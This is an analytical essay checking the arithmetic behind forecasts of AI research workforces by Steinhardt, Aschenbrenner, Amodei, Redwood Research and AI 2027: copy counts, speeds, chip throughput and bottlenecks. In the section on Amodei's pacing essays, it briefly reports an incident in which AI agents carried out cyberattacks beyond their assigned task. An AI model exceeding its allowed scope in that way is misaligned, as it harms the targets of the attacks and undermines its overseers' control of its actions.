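Steinhardt thanked "Leo Aschenbrenner" for comments on drafts of his post, so Aschenbrenner knew the calculation before it was published. In a footnote to his own essay, Aschenbrenner credits Steinhardt for the rule that one copy running k² times as fast can replace k³ copies. It is hard to establish that he took anything else from Steinhardt. His count of researchers uses a different method and a different thinking rate. Both men argue that copies can learn from one another's experience, but Steinhardt credited that argument to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Aschenbrenner could have met it elsewhere.

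Copies also run at five times human speed in both forecasts, but this seems to be a coincidence. Steinhardt's figure was a forecast for 2030. Aschenbrenner based his on GPT-4's speed at release, which was about human speed at the human thinking rate Steinhardt used and five times human speed at the rate Aschenbrenner used.

Aschenbrenner also misstated how far the rule extends. He wrote that in theory it works up to a k of 100 or more, which would make each copy 10,000 times faster. Steinhardt had claimed only that it works up to a k² of at least 100, or a k of 10. The error doesn't matter here, because Aschenbrenner needed a k of only about 5.

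He used the rule to suggest that the developer could run 1 million automated researchers at about 100 times human speed. Going from five times human speed to 100 is a 20-fold speed-up, so k² is 20, k is about 4.5, and one fast copy replaces k³, or about 90, slower ones. Dividing 100 million by 90 gives 1.1 million, which matches his figure, but the 100 million is a count of human-equivalents rather than copies. At five times human speed, the fleet has 20 million copies, and the trade leaves about 220,000.

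| | Copies | Speed against a person | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet before the trade | 20 million | 5× | 100 million |
| After the trade, by Steinhardt's rule | 220,000 | 100× | 22 million |
| Aschenbrenner's figure for the trade | 1 million | 100× | 100 million |
| His later forecast, with faster algorithms | 100 million | 100× | 10 billion |

By Aschenbrenner's figures, the fleet would do as much work after the trade as before it, although the rule says that throughput falls 4.5-fold.

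On real hardware, the loss of throughput can be much larger than Steinhardt's rule predicts. In *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA*, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis describes a configuration in which raising each user's output speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's throughput from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Throughput fell about thirtyfold for a tenfold gain in speed, whereas the rule predicts about a threefold loss. Aschenbrenner's 100 times human speed is only about 170 tokens a second, so that speed is achievable. But if reaching it reduced throughput thirtyfold, the fleet would have about 33,000 fast copies. This is a single configuration, and better software might reduce the loss.

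Aschenbrenner put more weight on better algorithms as a source of speed. He expected the automated researchers to begin by finding algorithms that would make them 10 or 100 times faster. There would then be 100 million of them, each working at 100 times human speed and doing a year's work in a few days. This forecast requires the same chips to produce 100 times as many tokens, and it doesn't use Steinhardt's rule.

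Aschenbrenner's evidence was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that matched the original GPT-4 on tests of reasoning a year later and ran about ten times faster. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, so a gain of this kind would enlarge the workforce. But Google had better models by the time Flash matched GPT-4. A developer that used its efficiency gains to run the first automated researchers faster couldn't use the same gains for the larger and more capable successors he expected soon.

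### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner uses "algorithmic progress" mainly to mean improvements that let developers get the same performance from less compute. He put the trend at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of 3.2, which compounds to 100,000 over ten years. He compared this gain with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. The automated researchers would repeat that step in a year, starting from AI already as good as an expert.

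He claimed that a million times more research effort would produce a tenfold acceleration, and he called this conservative, if anything. The million is rounded. Dividing 100 million copies by a lab of 300 people gives about 330,000, and elsewhere he wrote "more than 100,000x". Counting hours worked instead of researchers raises the ratio to about 1.5 million, because the copies run around the clock.

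A millionfold increase in research effort is six tenfold increases. If each one sped up progress by the same factor, that factor would need to be only about 1.5 to speed up progress tenfold overall. A workforce of 22 million would then speed up progress nearly eightfold, and even 1 million would speed it up by a factor of 4.6. Large errors in the headcount, including the one from Aschenbrenner's mistake about the trade, would therefore do little to weaken his conclusion.

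But he didn't derive the factor of ten from the size of the workforce. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, asks why such an enormous workforce should produce a decade of progress in a year, and not a century's or a millennium's worth. It also doubts that 100 million copies would work together efficiently, because they would have to communicate, correct errors and avoid duplicating work. It cites Brooks's law, the observation that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

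Aschenbrenner thought the copies would coordinate better than people do. A developer would have to teach the job to only one of them and could then replicate it, and they might share context directly. He pictured 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher behind many of the field's main advances, and warned against imagining junior programmers instead. Each copy would have read every machine-learning paper and could spend decades checking a single codebase.

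He based the factor of ten on a comparison between human researchers. Some make ten times as much progress as others with the same amount of compute, and he found it hard to imagine that automated researchers couldn't do the same.

### Too few chips for experiments

Research also takes experiments, and a developer with a million times more researchers wouldn't have a million times more chips to run experiments on. The copies might spend most of their time waiting for results. Aschenbrenner considered limited compute for experiments the most important bottleneck. He accepted that it made an overnight intelligence explosion implausible, but argued that the copies would still get at least ten times as much out of the available compute.

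Much of his case is about small experiments. Researchers usually test an idea on a small model and extrapolate, and the first transformer took only eight GPUs and a few days to train. By the time of the explosion, he expected the training cluster to be able to run 100,000 GPT-4-sized experiments a year, or tens of millions of GPT-3-sized ones. With 100 million researchers, that is one GPT-4-sized experiment a year for every thousand of them, and he imagined a thousand copies each spending the equivalent of a month checking the code before a run. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

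He also expected the copies to have better judgement about which experiments to run. An intern at a leading lab told him that they had suggested many experiments to a senior researcher, who kept saying he could already predict the results. A model trained on the outcomes of millions of experiments might predict results much better, and might learn to tell from the first 1 percent of a training run whether the rest was worth running. As the research produced more efficient algorithms, the same compute would also support more experiments. An algorithm that trains a model with a tenth of the compute allows ten times as many.

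The estimates of savings from fewer bugs have the best support, since they come from people who do this work, but they reach a factor of ten only at the top of the range. The rest of the gain would have to come from better judgement or better algorithms. Any estimate of the copies' judgement is a guess, particularly for new kinds of models that behave unlike anything in the copies' training data. Better algorithms can only sustain an acceleration that has already started, because the copies have to discover them first.

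Large training runs are another obstacle, because they take months. Aschenbrenner thought the developer could do only one or a few during the year and build many discoveries into each. He thought this was likely but "kind of scary", because AI would then improve in sudden jumps. Or the developer could give up one of the five orders of magnitude it had gained and finish a run in days.

Aschenbrenner credited his friend James Bradbury with perhaps the most compelling form of the objection about compute. Academic machine learning has at least tens of thousands of researchers, while perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the algorithmic progress at the frontier. Bradbury asked why the academics contribute so little if more researchers would speed up progress so dramatically, and answered that they don't have enough compute.

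Aschenbrenner gave other explanations. He thought there were only thousands of relevant academics after adjusting for quality, probably not many more than the labs employ. Until recently, most of them weren't working on language models. Those who were didn't know the labs' unpublished methods, so they often compared their ideas with badly tuned baselines, and nobody could tell whether the ideas were improvements. Academics also couldn't work at 100 times human speed or copy themselves, unlike the automated researchers he predicted.

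These explanations show that academia is a poor test of what extra researchers can do, because academics differ from lab staff in many ways besides compute. But that isn't evidence that extra researchers with the same compute would achieve much more. Some of the differences may also result from the shortage of compute, since it is hard to tune a baseline properly without enough chips to run it many times.

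Aschenbrenner also mentioned a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI, though it didn't seem to be making much faster algorithmic progress. Even if the rumour was true, it would show only that compute isn't enough by itself, which doesn't contradict Bradbury's point that researchers need it.

### The last tasks and the harder ideas

Economists have long observed that when machines take over most of a job, the remaining part limits the whole. If AI did 70 percent of a researcher's work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 3.3 times as fast. Aschenbrenner accepted this reasoning and expected the last tasks to be hard to automate. But he was forecasting the full automation of one small occupation, so work that stayed human in the rest of the economy wouldn't hold it back. He expected partial automation to last a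 few years at most:

| Period | State of automation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | Systems that almost replace engineers but have blind spots elsewhere | 1.5–2× |
| 2027–28 | Systems that automate over 90 percent of research | 3× or more |
| 2028–29 | Full automation | 10× or more |

He added that abilities would improve unevenly, so by the time AI could do the hardest part of the job, it would already be much better than people at other parts, such as coding. *Situational Awareness Summarized* finds no real argument for a delay of only a few years and calls the estimate "more of a gut-level guess". That seems fair, because Aschenbrenner mostly relied on the general pace of AI progress to predict when systems would be able to do the last tasks.

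He gave a more quantitative reply to the objection that ideas get harder to find. As researchers make the easy discoveries, each further improvement takes more effort, so 100 million automated researchers might only sustain the present rate of progress, or might produce a burst of progress that soon ends.

Aschenbrenner thought recent history was evidence against both possibilities. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years. Over the previous four years, the research staff of a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold, from tens of people to hundreds. If that pattern continued, keeping up the pace for another four years would take thousands of researchers, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if it took 100 million.

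The same figures suggest that the acceleration could sustain itself. Algorithms 100 times more efficient let the same chips run 100 times as many automated researchers, while the next 100-fold improvement takes only ten times as much research effort. Each round of progress would therefore provide more research effort than the next round needs.

In this arithmetic, all the progress comes from the growth in staff. But by his own estimate, training compute was growing about as fast as algorithmic efficiency, so it too would have grown about 100-fold over those four years. If labs needed that extra compute to test their ideas, a tenfold increase in staff alone wouldn't have produced a 100-fold improvement. The automated researchers would have to work with roughly the chips they started with, plus whatever compute their own discoveries saved.

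Aschenbrenner thought that going from hundreds of researchers to hundreds of millions would be a large enough one-time boost for AI to gain several orders of magnitude in efficiency before diminishing returns slowed progress, even if the process couldn't sustain itself indefinitely. There is a limit, since a gain of 25 orders of magnitude would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than ten operations, but he thought a gain of five was well within that limit. Language models still use as much computation on the word "and" as on the answer to a hard question, and people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need.

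## 2024 to 2026: the country of geniuses in a datacenter

In October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Dario Amodei described the AI workforce in *Machines of Loving Grace* as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a name that is still used. He asked how much good this country could do in its first five to ten years, mainly in medicine, mental health, poverty, government and work. He assumed for the sake of argument that it would arrive reasonably soon.

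He finds the term AGI imprecise and writes of "powerful AI" instead, by which he means a model with these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
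- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and finish them alone, asking for clarification as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The resources that trained it can run millions of instances of it, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or other software may slow it down.
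- The copies can work independently or together, as people do, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned for particular jobs.

The number of copies and their speed turn one remarkable employee into a workforce, and Amodei says very little about how he estimated either.

### The copies and their speed

He explains the speed in a footnote. AI systems in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, which he estimated was 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Larger models tend to be slower and better chips tend to speed them up, and he thought the two effects had roughly cancelled out by then.

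Amodei's larger multiple doesn't imply faster machines, because he compared models with people reading and writing, while Steinhardt and Aschenbrenner compared them with people thinking. If a page has 500 words, a model that writes it in 20 seconds produces about 33 tokens a second. A person typing one word a second would need more than eight minutes, so the model is 25 times as fast. But Steinhardt called 42 tokens a second five times human speed, so by his measure the same model is only about four times as fast as a person thinking.

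He published no derivation for the millions of instances. He wrote only that the number matches projected cluster sizes by about 2027, and he did not explain in any of the essay's 29 footnotes whose projections he meant or how much hardware an instance needs.

Aschenbrenner's figures allow a rough check of Amodei's claim. At the price Aschenbrenner used, an A100-equivalent generates about 33,000 tokens an hour, so two million copies generating 33 tokens a second would need about 7 million A100-equivalents. He expected training clusters to exceed 10 million by 2027. Amodei's claim fits that projection on the large assumption that a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner needs no more chip time per token than GPT-4 Turbo did.

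### A different kind of worker

Steinhardt had also assumed that the training hardware would be reused to run copies, and gave their speed as a multiple of human speed. Both ideas were circulating before Amodei wrote, and he doesn't mention Steinhardt or Aschenbrenner in his acknowledgements or footnotes. The resemblance alone isn't evidence that he took anything from them.

Steinhardt and Amodei describe very different workers. Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to have uneven skills and to need outside direction after every few days' worth of human work. Amodei's geniuses surpass the best people at almost everything and ask for help only when a task is unclear, so they need far fewer supervisors. Amodei thought they could arrive as early as 2026, four years before Steinhardt's date, but that they could also take much longer. Aschenbrenner's automated researchers of 2027 are more like Amodei's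 geniuses than like GPT-2030.

A forecast of chips and tokens can't establish that the copies will be geniuses, so Amodei assumes it in his definition. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he acknowledged that models have different strengths and weaknesses from people, but argued that they are improving fairly uniformly, so the unevenness "may not ultimately matter". That may be true in the long run, but if every skill improves at the same rate, the weakest one passes the human level last, and the country of geniuses can't fully arrive until it does.

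### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejected both the idea that such a workforce would transform the world in seconds or days and the opposite view, that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. To find a position between them, he used an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots hardly helps once it runs out of planes. He proposed asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

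He listed several things that could limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Even an enormously powerful computer could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than is possible now. Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow down clinical trials and much else. Physical laws also set limits that more thinking cannot remove.

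He expected the geniuses to find ways around most of these limits over time. They might invent a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or help design a better system of clinical trials. Progress would be slow at first relative to the amount of thinking available, then speed up.

Biology is his main example. He estimated that major discoveries, usually new tools or techniques such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. He thought that adding many more talented researchers could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

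His evidence is that a small number of people make these discoveries, frequently the same people repeatedly, and often through small projects that few others thought promising. This suggests that skill matters more than money or luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes in general. And because most of the discoveries don't depend on each other, researchers could pursue many of them at once.

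The CRISPR example is less conclusive than it looks, because a connection is much easier to see in hindsight. Amodei also doesn't separate the years when nobody had the idea from the years biologists spent on experiments they would have needed anyway. More intelligence would shorten only the first kind of delay.

The tenfold figure doesn't depend on whether the country has two million or fifty million inhabitants. Amodei thought that experiments and equipment need a certain number of rounds, and that each round takes a certain amount of time, but that a very large workforce could run many projects in parallel. He was therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, which would require no higher average speed but would leave too little time for the rounds.

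Even a tenfold speed-up is demanding, because experiments that nobody can shorten must take no more than a tenth of the time a line of research takes now. The part that can't go faster limits the whole, as with the last unautomated tasks in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

Drug approval is a good test of this. Amodei noted that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thought very effective drugs could be approved in about a year. But in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he put the typical time at 7 to 8 years and warned that, without reform, the number of new drugs would overwhelm the approval system. At that pace, even a drug the geniuses invented on their first day would need most of his 5 to 10 years to be approved. He suggested that regulators prepare to accept AI simulations instead of some slow experiments, such as toxicity tests on several animal species.

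Amodei applied the same reasoning to AI itself. He wrote in 2024 that powerful AI would probably help build more powerful AI, but that the effect would be "smaller than you might imagine" because returns to intelligence diminish there too. Aschenbrenner had built his forecast on that feedback loop. Both still forecast a speed-up of about ten times, Aschenbrenner for algorithms and Amodei for biology, and neither calculated it from the number of copies.

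### Anthropic's date and a way to test it

Amodei had said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Anthropic made a firmer forecast in March 2025, when it announced its recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan. Citing his essay, it wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

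The announcement lists four properties of powerful AI: intellect at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners, and the abilities to use a computer, work independently for long periods, and control physical equipment. It leaves out the millions of copies and their speed. One instance of a good enough model would satisfy that list, so by this wording Anthropic was not necessarily predicting a country of geniuses.

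That autumn, the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to turn the prediction into something that could fail. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reads the full definition, with its copies and speed, as implying that AI could do three things:

- carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would;
- do virtually all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
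- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States at once.

The post would count the prediction as false if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. It put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. It took Anthropic to mean about 50 percent, although "we expect" suggests more and "could" suggests less. Predictions made at 50 percent often fail, so one failure wouldn't by itself discredit Anthropic's judgement.

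The definition is unclear about whether a task of "weeks" would take a person weeks or the model weeks. At 10 to 100 times human speed, a model would do between ten weeks and almost two years of human work in one week.

The post also describes what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic was right, so that the forecast can be checked before 2027. It shortens the timeline of the scenario *AI 2027* to about 60 percent of its length and works backwards from March 2027.

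| Date | Speed-up of a company's research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Most engineering tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5× | Most engineering tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |
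| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Redwood Research expected progress to be three or four times slower than this, so that December 2026 would look like the table's March 2026. Its main reason was a trend from METR, a group that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. If the trend continued, AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real engineering. Redwood also expected AI to take a long time to gain the last few missing skills, and thought one to four years might pass between the automation of engineering and powerful AI.

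The post reports a serious counterargument with some sympathy. By late 2025 AI was fairly good at software engineering, which it could hardly do on its own eighteen months earlier. Another eighteen months at that pace might be enough to reach powerful AI, and a trend with such a short history is weak evidence against it. The post therefore gives more weight to very fast progress, but it still treats powerful AI by early 2027 as unlikely, even if AI took over all engineering in 2026.

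The table is a reconstruction, and Anthropic never endorsed it. Amodei had made one earlier prediction that people could check. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged that this hadn't come true, though it called the situation complicated. It also considered the measure poor, because AI can write most of the lines without making engineers much more productive. By January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) was putting AI's share of the programming behind Anthropic's own products at 90 percent.

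### Fifty million people, then a hundred million

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, Amodei repeated his definition almost word for word and turned to the dangers. He asked readers to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that a country of geniuses will appear in about 2027. It would have, "say, 50 million people", all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He added that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people, so the country could take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours.

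None of these numbers quite fits the definition before them, which gives millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei doesn't explain the differences, though his use of "say" suggests he picked a round number to make the danger vivid. The drop from hundreds to ten is the hardest to explain.

Waiting might explain it, since his definition allows for delays from the physical world and from software. A copy that thinks 200 times as fast as a person but acts only ten times as often would be idle for 95 percent of the time. These delays wouldn't necessarily waste hardware, because the chips could run other copies in the meantime. Models may also need many more words than a person to reach the same decision. The chips would then be busy throughout, and the speed would be less of an advantage.

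The population figure is also ambiguous. If it counts human-equivalents, 5 million copies at ten times human speed would be enough, which agrees with "millions of instances". The 50 million would then already include the tenfold speed, so adding the speed as a further advantage would count it twice. If Amodei meant 50 million separate copies, each ten times as fast as a person, they would do the work of 500 million people. Running that many copies at the writing speed in his 2024 footnote would need about 180 million A100-equivalents by Aschenbrenner's figures, far more than the 10 million he expected in a training cluster.

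A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote of 100 million geniuses, twice the earlier number and again without a calculation.

| Essay | Size of the country | Speed against a person | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | Millions of instances | 10–100× | Could be as early as 2026 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | 50 million people | Hundreds of times, or ten actions to one | Could be 1–2 years away |
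| *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) | 100 million geniuses | | Likely if scaling continues for "a year or two longer" |

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has stayed one or two years ahead as time has passed. He never gave it as a firm prediction, and in January he claimed only a "decent chance" of powerful AI within two years and a very strong chance within the next few. Some press coverage dropped the hedge. Axios said he believes "we will face" the country of geniuses within a year or two. Fortune (2026) kept the "may", but remarked that he had called this potentially the most serious threat in a century without saying which threat of a century ago he had in mind. Quartz counted the phrase about geniuses 12 times in his essay, which it read partly as a positioning statement by the head of an AI company.

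### Are the geniuses interchangeable?

The policy essay assigns 10 million geniuses to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to weapons research, and so on. This assumes that any of them can do any job and that the ten-millionth strategist is still worth having. Amodei's own argument about marginal returns gives some reason to doubt this, since a shortage of new intelligence reports would limit ten million strategists long before a shortage of ideas did.

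The LessWrong summary of Aschenbrenner's essay had already expressed doubt that so many copies could work together efficiently. Redwood Research also suggests that a large company may depend on its staff thinking in different ways. If so, an AI smarter than any Nobel Prize winner might be able to do any single job in the company but still need a lot of human help to run all of it. Redwood's post sets aside this reading of "country of geniuses" because nobody would call such an AI a country.

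The concern about variety deserves more weight. Copies of one model start with the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. If one copy overlooks a use for a bacterial protein, a million more may overlook it too, and Amodei's hopes for biology depend on connections of this kind. He allows for groups of copies with different fine-tuning, and a developer could also give them different information or make them try unusual approaches. It is unclear how much variety this would create, but the less it creates, the more misleading the number of copies becomes as a measure of the country's abilities.

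### From forecasting the pace to slowing it

Amodei's view of how AI affects its own development changed more than his definition did. In 2024 he played down the effect. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models, and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without people. He still thought it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI development or even slow it substantially. He hoped at most for a slight slowdown, which would be possible for democracies if they kept advanced chips from their rivals.

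By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he said that AI improving itself was "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet fully autonomously. His other reason for slowing down was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task.

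He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually agreements between governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In 2024 he had written that, on an aggressive timeline, AI might achieve its medical breakthroughs in 7 to 12 years, or 2031 to 2036. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates.

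A slowdown would make Redwood's test harder to interpret. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, it could be because Anthropic misjudged the technology or because companies held it back. Distinguishing the two would require evidence of what the models could do before any pause, such as the internal data Anthropic began to publish in 2026 about its agents.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. The blogger also objected that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence, which encourages other companies to race.

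## 2025: copies and speed in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo had objected to Steinhardt's forecast because he thought models would speed up AI research well before 2030. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how this could happen at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, AI takes over all of OpenBrain's coding in March 2027, and by December it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

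OpenBrain does this with 200,000 to 300,000 copies, far fewer than Aschenbrenner's 20 million or Amodei's millions. The scenario still borrows Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for them. AI 2027 works out the hardware in more detail than Aschenbrenner or Amodei did. It also separately estimates how much the copies would speed up research, and its estimate for the first copies is surprisingly low.

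### Six percent of one company's chips

The copy counts are based on *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by Romeo Dean, a co-author who was then a student at Harvard. Dean (2025) measured hardware in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. He expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Each year, factories would produce about 1.65 times as much chip area as the year before, and the chips would be about 1.35 times as efficient.

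He expected the leading AI company's share of this stock to rise from about 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. Its own compute would therefore grow about 40-fold, from around 500,000 H100-equivalents to as many as 20 million. He also estimated how the company would use them:

| Use of the company's compute | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
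| Generating training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring the models | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Aschenbrenner had assigned half of his chip fleet to the automated researchers. Dean assigned them 6 percent, because by then the company would have plenty of research labour but too few chips to test its ideas. Running more copies would leave even fewer chips for experiments.

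The number of copies is proportional to this share, so a company that chose 12 percent would have twice as many. Dean called his breakdown "a best guess not an informed forecast". He was more confident in his estimates of how many chips would exist and who would own them, which didn't depend on the rest of the scenario.

### Memory, batches and bandwidth

To estimate how many copies the chips could run, Dean imagined a chip that the company would design for running models in 2027. It is very large, costs about $600,000, and has the processing power of 100 H100s. Its memory holds 17.8 terabytes. Its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can move from memory to its processors each second, is 720 terabytes, equal to that of 200 H100s.

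In his example, 1,000 of these chips run a model with 10 trillion parameters. He estimated this size by starting from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with an estimated 200 billion active parameters. Training in early 2027 would use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training did, and he multiplied GPT-4o's parameter count by the square root of 1,000. This gives about 6.3 trillion, which he rounded up to 10 trillion.

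The number of copies depends first on memory. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 5 terabytes of each chip. Dean reserved 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the copies' caches. A cache stores the intermediate results for all the text a copy has read and written so far. Dean assumed an average of 20,000 tokens per copy, which take 25 gigabytes, so each chip has room for 440 copies. The copies share one set of parameters, and in each round the chip produces one token for each copy. The number of copies in a round is the batch size.

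The speed depends on bandwidth, because the chip has to read the 5 terabytes of parameters and the 11 terabytes of caches in every round. At 720 terabytes a second, it can do this 45 times a second, so each copy writes 45 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies.

To make the copies faster, Dean spread each model over ten chips and cut the batch size to ten. Ten chips can read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each round reads only about 5.3 terabytes because the smaller batch has few caches. Each copy therefore writes about 1,350 tokens a second, but the 100 groups of chips run only 1,000 copies in total.

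| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per loaded model | 1 | 10 |
| Copies per batch | 440 | 10 |
| Total copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Throughput (tokens per second) | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |
| Data read per token | 36 gigabytes | 530 gigabytes |

In Dean's estimate, making the copies 30 times faster reduces throughput about 15-fold because the batch is smaller. Each read of the parameters produces one token for each of 440 copies in the slow arrangement, but for only ten copies in the fast one. Steinhardt's k² rule gives a smaller loss, about 5.5-fold, which comes from dividing each matrix multiplication into smaller blocks.

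The 15-fold loss therefore depends on the batch size Dean chose. By his arithmetic, a batch of 440 spread over 30 chips would also run at 1,350 tokens a second, and the 1,000 chips would support about 14,700 copies with no loss of throughput. That would require 30 chips to exchange data almost without delay. Dean assumed only that ten could do so, and acknowledged that he hadn't fully accounted for communication between chips. SemiAnalysis measured a thirtyfold drop in throughput for a tenfold gain in speed in one example, which suggests the loss on real hardware can be much larger.

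The 440,000 copies are probably an overestimate too, because Dean counted memory and bandwidth but not arithmetic. At two FLOP per parameter, 19.8 million tokens a second would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A thousand chips, each equivalent to 100 H100s, can do about 10²⁰ at 16-bit precision and perhaps four times that at the 4-bit precision he assumed, so the copies would need nearly all of the chips' theoretical maximum. Elsewhere in the forecast, Dean assumed that chips achieve 30 to 40 percent of that maximum, which would cut the slow arrangement's throughput by more than half.

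The number of copies also depends on how much text each one works with. A copy working with 200,000 tokens of code and notes needs a cache ten times as large, so the same chips could run only 44,000 of them. Dean's memory figures are also inconsistent. His footnote lists 360 stacks of 24 gigabytes, which add up to 8.6 terabytes instead of 17.8. With 8.6 terabytes, each chip would have room for about 74 copies. This is probably a slip, since stacks of 48 gigabytes would come close to his total.

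### From 300,000 copies to 600,000

Dean's two arrangements are extremes. He expected the company to want speed and numbers about equally and picked a point between them for each quarter of 2027:

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips for AI researchers | Model size (parameters) | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Throughput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
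| Second | 6,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Third | 8,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

The models shrink because he expected the AI researchers to find ways to get the same abilities, and later much greater ones, from fewer parameters.

In this calculation, running each copy five times as fast reduces total output by only about an eighth. If the 4,000 chips ran as many copies as possible, they would run 1.76 million at 45 tokens a second each, or 79 million tokens a second in total. The faster setup, with groups of four chips and 300 copies per batch, would give exactly his numbers for the first quarter.

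In his summary, Dean gave a larger workforce for the end of the year, about 1 million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. This is about 670 tokens a second per copy, and their total throughput is 2.6 times his fourth-quarter figure. The quarterly figures are averages, so the company would have more chips than the fourth-quarter average by the end of December, but probably not 2.6 times as many.

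The larger figure, 670 million tokens a second, would also require smaller caches. If each copy still needed a 25-gigabyte cache, one of Dean's chips could produce at most 28,800 tokens a second, however small the model, and 10,000 chips could produce at most 288 million. Each cache would have to be smaller than 11 gigabytes to reach the larger figure. That is possible, since smaller models usually need smaller caches, but Dean didn't explain the difference.

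In the scenario itself, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed in March 2027, and 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, at about 50 times human speed in September. The human thinking rate here is 10 words (about 13 tokens) a second, or 600 words a minute, compared with Steinhardt's 380. At this rate, the March workforce produces about 80 million tokens a second and the September one about 200 million. Both are close to Dean's throughput for the same quarter, so the scenario divides roughly the same output among fewer, faster copies than Dean's forecast does.

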